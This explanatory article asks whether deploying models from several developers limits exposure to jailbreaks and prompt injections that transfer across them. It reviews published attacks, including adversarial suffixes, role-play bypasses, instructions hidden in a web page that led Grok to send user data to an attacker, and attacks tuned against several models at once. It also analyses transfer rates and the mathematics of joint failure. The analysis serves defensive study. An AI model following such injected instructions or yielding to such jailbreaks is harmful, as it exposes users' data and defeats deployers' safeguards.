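# Whether mixing AI models from several developers limits exposure to jailbreaks that work across them

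## Cross-developer jailbreaks and the ways of combining models

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon or revealing another person's data. Some jailbreaks work on models from several developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A deployer, an organisation that builds a product or service on one or more of these models, may therefore be vulnerable to the same attack whichever model it picks. It can respond by using models from two or more developers together, so that an attack has to get past more than one model, or at least can reach only part of the system at once. Engineers have long protected critical systems in a similar way, with a backup of a different design. Whether this works for language models depends on how often the same input defeats both models and on how the deployer has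 connected them.

### Jailbreaks, injections and the word "universal"

The user is the attacker in an ordinary jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect prompt injection. In an injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account) reads, and the agent acts on them. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how Rony Utevsky, a researcher at Adversa, hid instructions in a web page. When a user asked the assistant Grok to summarise the page, Grok sent the user's personal data to an address under the attacker's control. The same method got past safety rules in Google's Gemini, so injections, like jailbreaks, can work across models from different developers. The damage from an injection depends heavily on the agent's permissions. Security writers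 often use "prompt injection" for both kinds of attack, which makes their claims harder to compare.

A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on many harmful requests, so the attacker can swap in a new request and keep the rest. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, uses the word in roughly this sense. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) contrasts a one-off toxic reply with a recipe that keeps producing accurate, harmful answers over the many exchanges a harmful project needs. Transfer is a separate property, which an attack has if it works on one model and also works, unchanged, on another. A universal jailbreak may fail on every model except the one it came from, and an attack that extracts only one kind of answer may work on five models. In headlines, "universal" often means that an attack transfers, or that it both transfers and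 works on many requests.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed against a given model or system. The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful against one model that also work, unchanged, on another. If 100 attacks defeat model A and 30 of them also defeat model B, the transfer rate from A to B is 30%. The rate from B to A may be quite different. Both rates depend on what the tester counts as a success. Some testers count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others count only answers that would help someone do harm.

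### What researchers disclosed in 2023 and 2025

The best-known early case is in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023), which used an automated search to find suffixes, strings of characters that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. The search requires access to a model's internal parameters, so the team ran it on freely downloadable models and then tried the results on commercial ones. One suffix was universal, meaning it worked across many requests. The team tuned it on 25 harmful requests to Vicuna, an open model, and it worked on 98 of 100 new requests to that model. Other suffixes, which the team tuned on Vicuna and a second open family called Guanaco, transferred to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

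The suffixes' success rates varied widely between models. Zou and colleagues sent each commercial model 388 harmful requests, tried several suffixes on each, and counted a success if any suffix drew a reasonable attempt at the harmful task. The attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4, 66.0% to Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% to Anthropic's Claude 1 and 2.1% to Claude 2. The PaLM-2 figure is slightly inflated because the team drew eight answers from that model each time and needed only one to comply. Without a suffix, 8.0% of the requests succeeded on GPT-4 and fewer on the other models.

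Zou and colleagues told the companies before publishing. On the web page that accompanies the paper, they said they expected some of the exact strings to stop working in time, but thought it unclear whether developers could ever fully fix the underlying problem. Metz (2023) similarly reported in The New York Times that the companies could block particular suffixes, but anyone with the method could quickly make more. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, later tested suffixes of this type across 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that some suffixes work on many more requests than others do. The 2023 paper shows that an attack can cross between developers, but it is too old to indicate how often that happens with the models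 on sale today.

Two more disclosures came a day apart in April 2025, and these attacks used ordinary readable language. On 24 April a team at the security company HiddenLayer announced a technique that combined role-play with a method the team had developed. McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, wrote that an attacker could design a single prompt to work across all the major frontier models. Their colleague Sestito (2025), in *Universal Bypass Discovery*, listed the affected models, which came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen family) and Mistral, and included Microsoft's Copilot. Sestito gave no success rates, so the list shows that the technique worked on each model but not how reliably. Sestito also argued that developers would find the flaw extremely difficult to fix, and recommended HiddenLayer's own monitoring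 product. The claim about the flaw may be right, but the company has a commercial interest in it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the listed models with newer ones, and the 2025 posts do not show whether the technique works on those.

The other disclosure came from the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects and publishes reports of security flaws. Its vulnerability note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, appeared on 25 April 2025. David Kuzsmar had reported a jailbreak he called Inception, which worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service. Jacob Liddle had reported another that worked on all of these except Meta AI. Each jailbreak worked with almost identical wording on every service it affected. The center took this as a sign of a systemic weakness,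 though it rated the jailbreaks on their own as low in severity.

It is hard to establish whether these jailbreaks were fixed. According to the note's summary, various companies sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but its record of replies has a statement from only one of seven companies, DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the matter a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw. Its status for Inception is "Not Affected", although it appears in the list of affected services. There is one later report, which is second-hand and comes from a single researcher. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item that retells an article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that he found Claude still open to a jailbreak named Inception, with the same prompts, after Anthropic had marked his report as resolved. If he is right, a deployer should not assume that one developer, or all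 of them, will have fixed a jailbreak once it is public.

### Four ways to connect two models

A company that sells household appliances might run a customer-service assistant. Customers type questions and attach receipts, and the assistant can look up orders and issue refunds. The company can use model A from one developer and model B from another. An attacker might want a refund he isn't owed, another customer's address, or a free chatbot that will write things it shouldn't. The company can combine the two models in four ways.

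**Routing** sends each request to one model from the pool. The company might split messages at random, or send billing questions to A and repair questions to B. If half the traffic goes to each, a jailbreak that defeats only A works on A's half. This limits what the attack can reach at any moment, but no second model backs up the one that receives the message.

**An ensemble** sends the same request to both models and combines their answers by a rule. When a customer asks for a refund, A and B each decide whether to grant it, and the company might pay only if both approve. An attacker then has to jailbreak both models with one message. If the company pays when either model approves, the attacker needs to jailbreak only one, so adding the second model makes the attack easier.

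In **cross-checking**, one model judges another's input or output and can block it. For example, model A might draft a reply to a customer while model B checks the customer's message, or A's draft, and blocks anything suspicious. The checker can be a general-purpose model or a guard model, which is trained specifically to classify prompts or answers as allowed or not. Both kinds of checker cause some false refusals, in which the system wrongly blocks a legitimate request, such as a question about whether a cleaning chemical is dangerous.

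In **delegation**, one model hands part of a task to another and relies on its report. For example, model A talks to a customer and asks model B to read the attached receipt and give the purchase date. If an attacker has planted instructions in the receipt, B may report a false date, and A, which never sees the receipt, will issue the refund based on that date. Companies usually delegate to save money or to use a model that is better at some job. The attacker may need to defeat only one of the two models, although the combination can look like a mixed defence from outside.

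We can infer very little about a company's safety just from knowing that it uses models from two developers. The company wants to reduce its exposure, meaning what one jailbreak can reach in its system. Exposure can be measured as the expected share of traffic affected, the chance that any traffic is affected, or the chance that all of it is, and a change that improves one of these can worsen another.

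### A second host is not a second developer

A deployer can also buy from two companies and still have only one model. The vendor, the company that sells access to a model, may be its developer or a host, typically a cloud company that runs the developer's model on its own machines. If the appliance company buys Claude both from Anthropic and through Amazon's Bedrock service, it has protected itself against an outage at either one, but an input that jailbreaks the model itself will generally work in both places.

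The mistake is easy to make because many deployers reach their models through a gateway, software or a service that connects them to several developers' models, and a gateway may list one model under several hosts' names. Product names cause the same confusion. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so the eight services in the 2025 CERT note were not eight separately built models.

Hosts differ in the checks they run around a model. Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, found that one jailbreak affected both open and closed models when the vendor did not check the form of incoming requests, and that some vendors already ran such a check while others did not. Adding a second host can therefore change the safeguards, and it weakens them if that host is laxer than the first.

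### The hope and the doubt

The case for mixing models depends on their being built separately. Each developer chooses its own training data, uses its own methods to teach its models to refuse, and adds its own filters. A jailbreak exploits a gap left by one developer's process, and there is no particular reason for another's to leave the same gap. Mixing is meant to reduce joint failure, in which the same input defeats two models. If each model fell to one attack in ten and the failures were independent, both would fall to only one in a hundred. A company that requires both models to approve a refund would then cut successful attacks tenfold for the price of a second subscription.

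There is evidence that developers' models differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. The gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in 2023 is one example. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and found that it varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it broke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Davies said the time his team needed also varied, from about 30 minutes for some developers' latest models to about five hours for others, though the team had broken every model it tried.

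These results show that some models are stronger than others, but mixing models limits exposure only if they fail on different inputs. Suppose every attack that defeats model A also defeats model B, and B falls to many more besides. The two would score very differently on a leaderboard, yet having B check A would stop none of the attacks that get past A, so the company would do just as well with A alone.

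Models from different developers may not fail independently in practice, because developers may share training data and methods, and therefore weaknesses. Soon after the 2023 suffixes appeared, *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, described their transfer to other companies' models as a sign that many AI systems may have vulnerabilities in common. Zou and colleagues suspected that their attack transferred best to OpenAI's models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The usual measure of this overlap is failure correlation, which is how far two models' failures coincide beyond chance, with 0 meaning independence. The one-in-a-hundred figure assumes a correlation of 0.

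An adaptive attacker, who adjusts the attack to the system in use, makes the assumption even harder to defend because he can look from the start for inputs that defeat both models. The 2023 search already worked this way, scoring each candidate suffix against several models at once. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues tuned on Vicuna alone succeeded on 2.6% of requests to Claude 1. After they added the Guanaco models to the search, a single suffix succeeded on 37.6% of them, although the rate on GPT-4 fell from 34.5% to 29.1%.

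## Calculating what each arrangement can change

The tenfold improvement in the refund example depended on a failure correlation of zero. Without that assumption, the appliance company can work out what a second model would change only if it knows how often attacks defeat model A, how often they defeat model B, and how much those failures overlap.

### The joint-failure formula

Take one attack at random from those the company expects to face. Let p1 be the probability that it defeats model A, p2 the probability that it defeats model B, and r the failure correlation. The probability that it defeats both is:

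joint failure = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

If failures were independent, the probability of joint failure would be p1·p2. The remaining term corrects for overlap. Its square root is A's standard deviation multiplied by B's, because a yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of √(p(1−p)). The correlation r is defined as the actual probability of joint failure minus p1·p2, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging that definition gives the formula, which is exact, but only if both parts face the same input. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note that it is exact for safeguards placed around a single model.

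Joint failure can't exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, because every attack that defeats both models counts toward both rates. This limits r too. It can reach 1 only if the two models fail on exactly the same attacks, which requires p1 to equal p2. Suppose A falls to 2% of attacks and B to 40%. Joint failure is then at most 0.02, which caps r at about 0.175. At a correlation of 0.17, nearly every attack that defeats A also defeats B, even though 0.17 sounds close to independence. A deployer comparing r across pairs of models therefore needs to look at p1 and p2 as well.

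Dividing joint failure by p1 gives the transfer rate from A to B. If each model falls to 10% of attacks, chance alone would produce a transfer rate of 10%, while an r of 0.3 would raise it to 37%. When B checks A, it stops the attacks that defeat A but don't transfer.

### Splitting traffic between equally strong models

Suppose someone posts a new jailbreak online, p1 and p2 are both 0.10, and the company sends half its traffic to each model. The expected share of traffic affected is the average of p1 and p2, weighted by each model's share of the traffic, which is 0.10 here. The chance that all traffic is affected is the joint failure probability. The chance that at least some is affected is p1 + p2 minus the joint failure probability, since adding p1 and p2 counts the shared failures twice.

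| Measure of exposure | One model | Two models, r = 0 | Two models, r = 0.3 | Two models, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share affected | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance that all is affected | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.082 |
| Chance that some is affected | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.163 | 0.118 |

The expected share stays at 0.10 at any correlation, because averages add the same way whether or not failures coincide. Splitting traffic makes total failure rarer and partial failure more common. If the models fail independently, a jailbreak is one-tenth as likely to work on the whole assistant and almost twice as likely to work on half of it. At a correlation of 0.8, both effects are small.

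Whether this is a good trade depends on how the damage grows with the traffic a jailbreak reaches. If the company loses money in proportion to that traffic, it loses the same on average with one model or two. Splitting helps if the company could switch off the compromised model and serve everyone from the other, because then it should care most about avoiding total failure. But if one successful attack could expose the whole customer database, splitting makes that disaster more likely.

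### When one model is much weaker

Now suppose p1 is 0.02 and p2 is 0.40. Splitting traffic evenly gives an expected affected share of 0.21, about ten times the share from using A alone. The chance that some traffic is affected is at least 0.40. The only benefit is a lower chance that all traffic is affected, which falls from 0.02 to 0.008 if the models fail independently, and by less if they tend to fail together.

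If one model checks the other and can veto its answer, an attack has to get past both, so the share of attacks that succeed is at most 0.02. It doesn't matter which model drafts and which checks, as long as each is vulnerable to the same attacks in either role. The company's exposure is therefore either 0.21 or at most 0.02, depending on how it connects the same two models.

Using A alone also gives 0.02. A company that starts with B, adds A as a checker and reports that successful jailbreaks fell by 95% may be right, but it could have got the same result by replacing B with A. The fair way to judge whether mixing models made a system safer is to compare it with the stronger model alone.

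### What happens when the attacker tries again

The figures for split traffic describe a single attempt by each attacker. If the company routes every message at random, an attacker whose jailbreak works only on A can keep sending it until A receives it. With half the traffic going to A, the chance of reaching it within three tries is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. In general, if a share s of the traffic goes to a vulnerable model, the chance of reaching it within k tries is 1 − (1−s)^k. If that share is only a tenth, the attacker needs more tries but still has about a 90% chance of reaching the model within 22.

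A persistent attacker needs a jailbreak to work on only some of the traffic, and diversity raises the chance that it will. In the equal case, a random jailbreak succeeds within three tries with probability 0.17 when r = 0 and 0.11 when r = 0.8, compared with 0.10 for a single model. The company can prevent simple retries by permanently assigning each customer to one model, unless the attacker can open new accounts. A veto doesn't have this weakness, because every attempt has to get past both models. A repeated attempt may still succeed, though, because models' answers vary from run to run.

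### Rules for combining answers

In an ensemble of two models, an attack defeats the first with probability p1, the second with probability p2, and both with probability p12. If either model may answer, the attack succeeds with probability p1 + p2 − p12. If both must agree, it succeeds with probability p12. A majority rule needs at least three models, and the attack has to defeat more than half of them.

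If three models each fail against 10% of attacks, independently of one another, an attack succeeds 27.1% of the time when any one model can answer alone, 2.8% under a majority vote, and 0.1% when all three must agree. The majority figure comes from 3p² − 2p³, where p is each model's failure probability. This is smaller than p only when p is below one half. If each model fails against 60% of attacks, a majority vote fails against about 65%.

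Requiring agreement works best where the system has a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. Under that rule, trains sometimes wait unnecessarily, just as the appliance company's system would sometimes refuse legitimate requests.

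The false-refusal formula mirrors the one for attacks. Let q1 and q2 be the shares of legitimate requests that each model wrongly blocks, and c the correlation between those errors. If both models must approve, the system wrongly blocks this share:

false refusals = q1 + q2 − [q1·q2 + c·√(q1(1−q1)·q2(1−q2))]

If either model may answer, a legitimate request fails only when both models block it, so the failure rate is the share of legitimate requests that both block. Suppose each model wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests. Requiring both to approve raises the rate to 9.75% if their errors are independent and leaves it at 5% if they coincide completely. With that requirement, the company would ideally want two models that are vulnerable to different jailbreaks but wrongly block the same legitimate requests.

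Such calculations can be far from what a finished system does. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around the open model Vicuna and let any one of them stop a request. With one safeguard at a time, the system refused between 8% and 39% of 100 harmless prompts. The combined rate would be 39% if these refusals overlapped perfectly and 81% if they were independent. In fact, 60% of the prompts were refused in at least one of these tests, so there was some overlap. But with all seven safeguards running together, the system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that it had not refused with any single safeguard. Some of the safeguards altered the prompt or the way the model produced its answer, which changed what the others did.

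The same thing happened with attacks. After removing the strongest safeguard, Alotaibi and Ahmed tuned attacks against each of the remaining six separately, and 47% of harmful requests got past all six. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through, with an automated grader deciding which answers counted as harmful. A deployer might make an estimate like the 47% from separate test results, and it was too optimistic. It isn't strictly a joint failure rate, because the attacker used a different prompt against each safeguard. Two models that read the same message without altering it should interfere with each other less, but an attacker can still target both at once.

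### The first test of independence

Software engineers relied on the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority's answer. The method's promised reliability depended on the teams making different mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the first experiment designed to test this. Nine students at one American university and 18 at another each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

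Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and every shared fault they had analysed involved programs from both universities. For instance, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

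Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had never claimed that the method was useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that, on the same data, groups of three programs voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups of three were considerably worse than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular choice.

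Programs written by AI also tend to fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 task to coding agents from five product families, which produced 48 acceptable programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many pairs of programs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one exceptionally bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it.

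Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Across all combinations, voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement it would have given if their failures were independent, compared with 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Using different models helped, but failures coincided more strongly on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. That is a bad sign for security, because attackers look for unusual inputs. The percentages don't carry over to jailbreaks, though, because the study measured coding errors on inputs that nobody chose to cause harm.

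### Some inputs are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. It defines an input's difficulty as the probability that a program by a randomly chosen programmer would fail on it. For any one input, two programs picked at random fail independently. Across all inputs they don't, because a failure by one program is evidence that the input was hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. The probability that both fail on a random input is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of difficulty across inputs, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

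Their illustration uses two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, even though neither coin influences the other.

With jailbreaks the effect could be much larger. In an invented example, 90% of attacks are crude and defeat any given model 2% of the time, while the other 10% are strong and defeat it 82% of the time. Each model then falls to 10% of attacks overall, as in the equal case above. In any pair of models, 6.8% of attacks defeat both, so their failures have a correlation of 0.64, even if their developers shared no data or methods. A majority vote among three models falls to 9.3% of attacks, which is barely better than one model. If the models failed independently, it would fall to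 2.8%.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty matters in this way for real attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which harmful requests got past each of six safeguards, leaving out the strongest one in their set. The average correlation between pairs of safeguards was 0.585, but it fell to 0.171 when they controlled for how easily each request succeeded with no safeguard. These safeguards all protected the same model, so the result doesn't show how much of the overlap between different developers' models is also due to difficulty.

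The correlation also changes with the mix of attacks. In the invented example, an attacker who can recognise the strong attacks will send only those. The correlation among them is zero, but each model still falls to 82% of them and a pair that must agree falls to 67%. A majority of three falls to 91%, so majority voting is worse than using one model. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding voters makes failure more likely on any input that defeats more than half of the possible programs. They also doubted that a single correlation number could describe how programs fail together. The formula for two models is exact for a given set of attacks, but a deployer needs to know which attacks were used to calculate r.

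*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) gives a more hopeful result by allowing the teams to use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. The variance in the earlier result then becomes a covariance, which measures whether inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. This covariance can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose half of all attacks use role-play and defeat A 18% of the time and B 2% of the time, while the other half use rare languages and have the opposite rates. Each model still fails against 10% of attacks, but only 0.36% of attacks defeat both, compared with 1% if the models failed independently.

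Littlewood and colleagues thought this might be little more than a mathematical curiosity, because they saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real system. They still expected different methods to do better, on average, than several teams using the same method, provided the methods were about equally reliable. This gives deployers a reason to prefer models whose developers train them differently, but they would have to test the chosen pair to measure the benefit.

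## Reading the published transfer rates

A deployer will rarely find the figure that the joint-failure formula requires for its own two models. Researchers more often publish transfer rates, which are easy to mistake for joint failure rates or for the chance that an ordinary attack will work.

### The 2026 prompt injection competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In three weeks, 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and the contestant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if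 the agent carried out the attacker's instruction and did not mention it in its reply to the user. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To measure transfer, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran each once on every model that could handle the scenario. The results depended heavily on where the attacks came from.

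| Model the attacks had already beaten | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more (a rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Suppose the appliance company runs its assistant on Opus 4.5 and adds a second model that does the same job and must agree before the assistant acts. At these rates, the second model would stop between 19% and 56% of the attacks that got past Opus. If the company started with Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, adding Opus 4.5 would stop nearly all the attacks that got past Qwen, but so would switching to Opus alone.

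Averages over the whole set are harder to interpret. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those had beaten it before, and more than 15 came from Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model. That leaves at most about 30 successes among the 2,342 attacks from other developers' models, or little more than 1%. This low rate is weaker evidence for pairing Opus with another developer's model than it appears, because 70% of the attacks came from the seven models outside the Claude, GPT and Grok families, most of which were easier to beat. Contestants found far fewer attacks that worked on the strong models, so those attacks barely affect the average.

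### Why a row is not a column

In a transfer matrix, each row usually shows the results of attacks from one source model, and each column shows the results against one target model. The rates from A to B and from B to A are in separate cells and can differ greatly.

Part of the difference between the A-to-B and B-to-A transfer rates comes from how they are calculated. Both start with the number of attacks that defeat both models, but the A-to-B rate divides it by the number that defeat A, and the B-to-A rate by the number that defeat B. In the earlier example, where 2% of attacks defeat A and 40% defeat B, the transfer rate would be 40% from A to B and 2% from B to A even if the models failed independently. If both models face the same pool of attacks, the A-to-B rate divided by the B-to-A rate always equals B's failure rate divided by A's, however correlated their failures are. Unequal transfer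 rates therefore show that one model is stronger, but not whether the two tend to fail together.

The size of the rates is more informative. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 did better than other attacks against a third model, which would not be expected if failures were independent. When Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was allowed to reason first, 30% of all the attacks succeeded against it, compared with at least 44% of those that had beaten Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, whereas simpler tricks work only on weak models. The earlier model of input difficulty predicts much the same pattern but doesn't explain what makes an attack difficult to resist.

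The row for Opus 4.5 is based on only 44 attacks, so a measured rate of 44% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 59%. That range is too narrow if some of the attacks are close copies of one another. This is likely, because the 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of all activity, and attacks on Opus succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios in the contest's two main waves.

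### Attacks that work only some of the time

The organisers also reran each attack on the model it had originally worked against, and many failed. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, as did those on some of the weakest models. Since a model's answers vary between runs, a contestant who tries an attack repeatedly will submit the run in which it worked.

Even two identical models can have a measured transfer rate well below 100%, because the same attack may work on one try and fail on the next. If each attack has a 50% chance of working on either model, a researcher who replays the attacks once will measure a transfer rate of 50%. Adding the second model with a veto does stop half of the attacks that get past the first, so an attack tried once gets through 25% of the time. But a second copy of the first model would do the same, and an attacker who can try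 three times gets through 58% of the time.

Each transfer rate in the matrix should therefore be compared with the source model's own rerun rate, not with 100%. If attacks that first succeeded on model A work 60% of the time when rerun on A and 45% of the time on B, then B is three quarters as vulnerable to them as A. Reporting only that "55% of attacks failed to transfer" would make B look much safer than that. Readers can't make this correction if a study never reran the attacks on the source model.

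### What a collection of successes leaves out

Each of the 2,679 attacks worked against at least one model. A collection like this is useful for measuring transfer but not for calculating failure correlation, because it leaves out every attack that failed on both models.

Leaving out attacks that defeat neither model can badly distort the correlation between the models' failures. In an invented example, out of 1,000 attacks, 50 defeat A and 50 defeat B, including 5 that defeat both. The correlation is slightly positive, at about 0.05. If the researcher keeps only the 95 attacks that defeated at least one model, each model falls to 53% of them and only 5% defeat both. The same formula then gives a correlation of −0.9, so the models appear to complement each other almost perfectly. The transfer rate from A to B is 10% in both cases because it counts only attacks that defeated A.

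Contestants in the 2026 contest could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, although the organisers hid the models' names. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may make attacks look more transferable than they would if different people had attacked each model separately. The matrix therefore partly reflects how the contestants worked, as well as how similar the models are. A deployer might not want to correct for this, since real attackers reuse ideas too.

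The best example of reuse is a template that worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. It presented the attacker's instructions as part of a simulated environment. The organisers grouped successful attacks with nearly identical wording, and the largest group was 63 attacks using this template, all written by one contestant. This is about as close to a universal, cross-developer attack as the contest produced. Another group also worked on nine models, but in only three scenarios, and nine people contributed to it.

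"Worked on nine models" means that at least one version of the template succeeded at least once on each of the nine. The contestant changed a few words between versions, so this isn't transfer in the strict sense, and the count leaves out failed attempts. At the other extreme, the organisers published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL and didn't work on any closed model.

### Do models from one developer fail alike?

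*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger contest on the same platform. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. When the organisers tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others, they found the same asymmetry: attacks that had beaten strong models tended to work on weak ones too. They also found that models from one developer had similar weaknesses, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

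Attacks probably transfer better between models from the same developer, which gives a deployer who has already decided to use two models a reason to get them from different developers. The 2026 matrix offers some support, because Sonnet 4.5, also an Anthropic model, was the only other model whose attacks beat Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time. However, Sonnet was also among the hardest models to beat, so its attacks might have done well on Opus even if the two had come from different developers. Attacks from Haiku 4.5, the third Anthropic model in the contest, didn't reach 10% against Opus. The effect of sharing a developer is therefore hard to separate from the effect of similar strength.

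The 2025 contest also suggests that the transfer rate for a single attack understates what an attacker with a collection of attacks can do. Its organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which contestants had never attacked. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when the organisers tried one attack per scenario, and most models did so in nearly all scenarios when they tried ten.

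With only minimal changes to fit each scenario, one attack in that collection worked in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models, and in 33% on each of Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It transferred to models from two other developers, but worked noticeably less often on them than on the Gemini models.

The results of both contests may not apply to ordinary jailbreaks. In 2025, contestants could either type an attack to the agent as its user or plant it in material that the agent would read. Planted attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and typed ones 5.7%. An ordinary jailbreak gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, such as giving a user a weapon recipe. In the 2026 scenarios, by contrast, the harmful action was deliberately close to the agent's normal work, such as marking an important email as read, and the model's mistake was to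 follow instructions from the wrong person. Two models might share one of these weaknesses but not the other.

The 2026 organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters they normally run around their models. The matrix therefore compares the models alone, whereas a deployer buys a model with whatever filters its vendor applies.

### Jailbreaks evolved on open models

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence on jailbreaks by users. It used an automated search to develop conversations that lead a model towards a harmful answer. The study used 50 harmful requests and four open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 20B and 120B versions (the numbers are billions of parameters). A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 5. A score of 4, which counts as success here, means nearly complete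 instructions that a competent person could follow with a little more research.

The search found successful attacks for all 50 requests on three of the models and for 90% of them on gpt-oss-120B. The team then replayed attacks from each model on the other three, with these success rates:

| Attacks found on | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
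| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

In this matrix, attacks from Llama worked on gpt-oss-20B 8% of the time, while attacks from gpt-oss-20B worked on Llama 70% of the time. A deployer who read the wrong one of these two cells would misjudge the transfer rate by a factor of almost nine.

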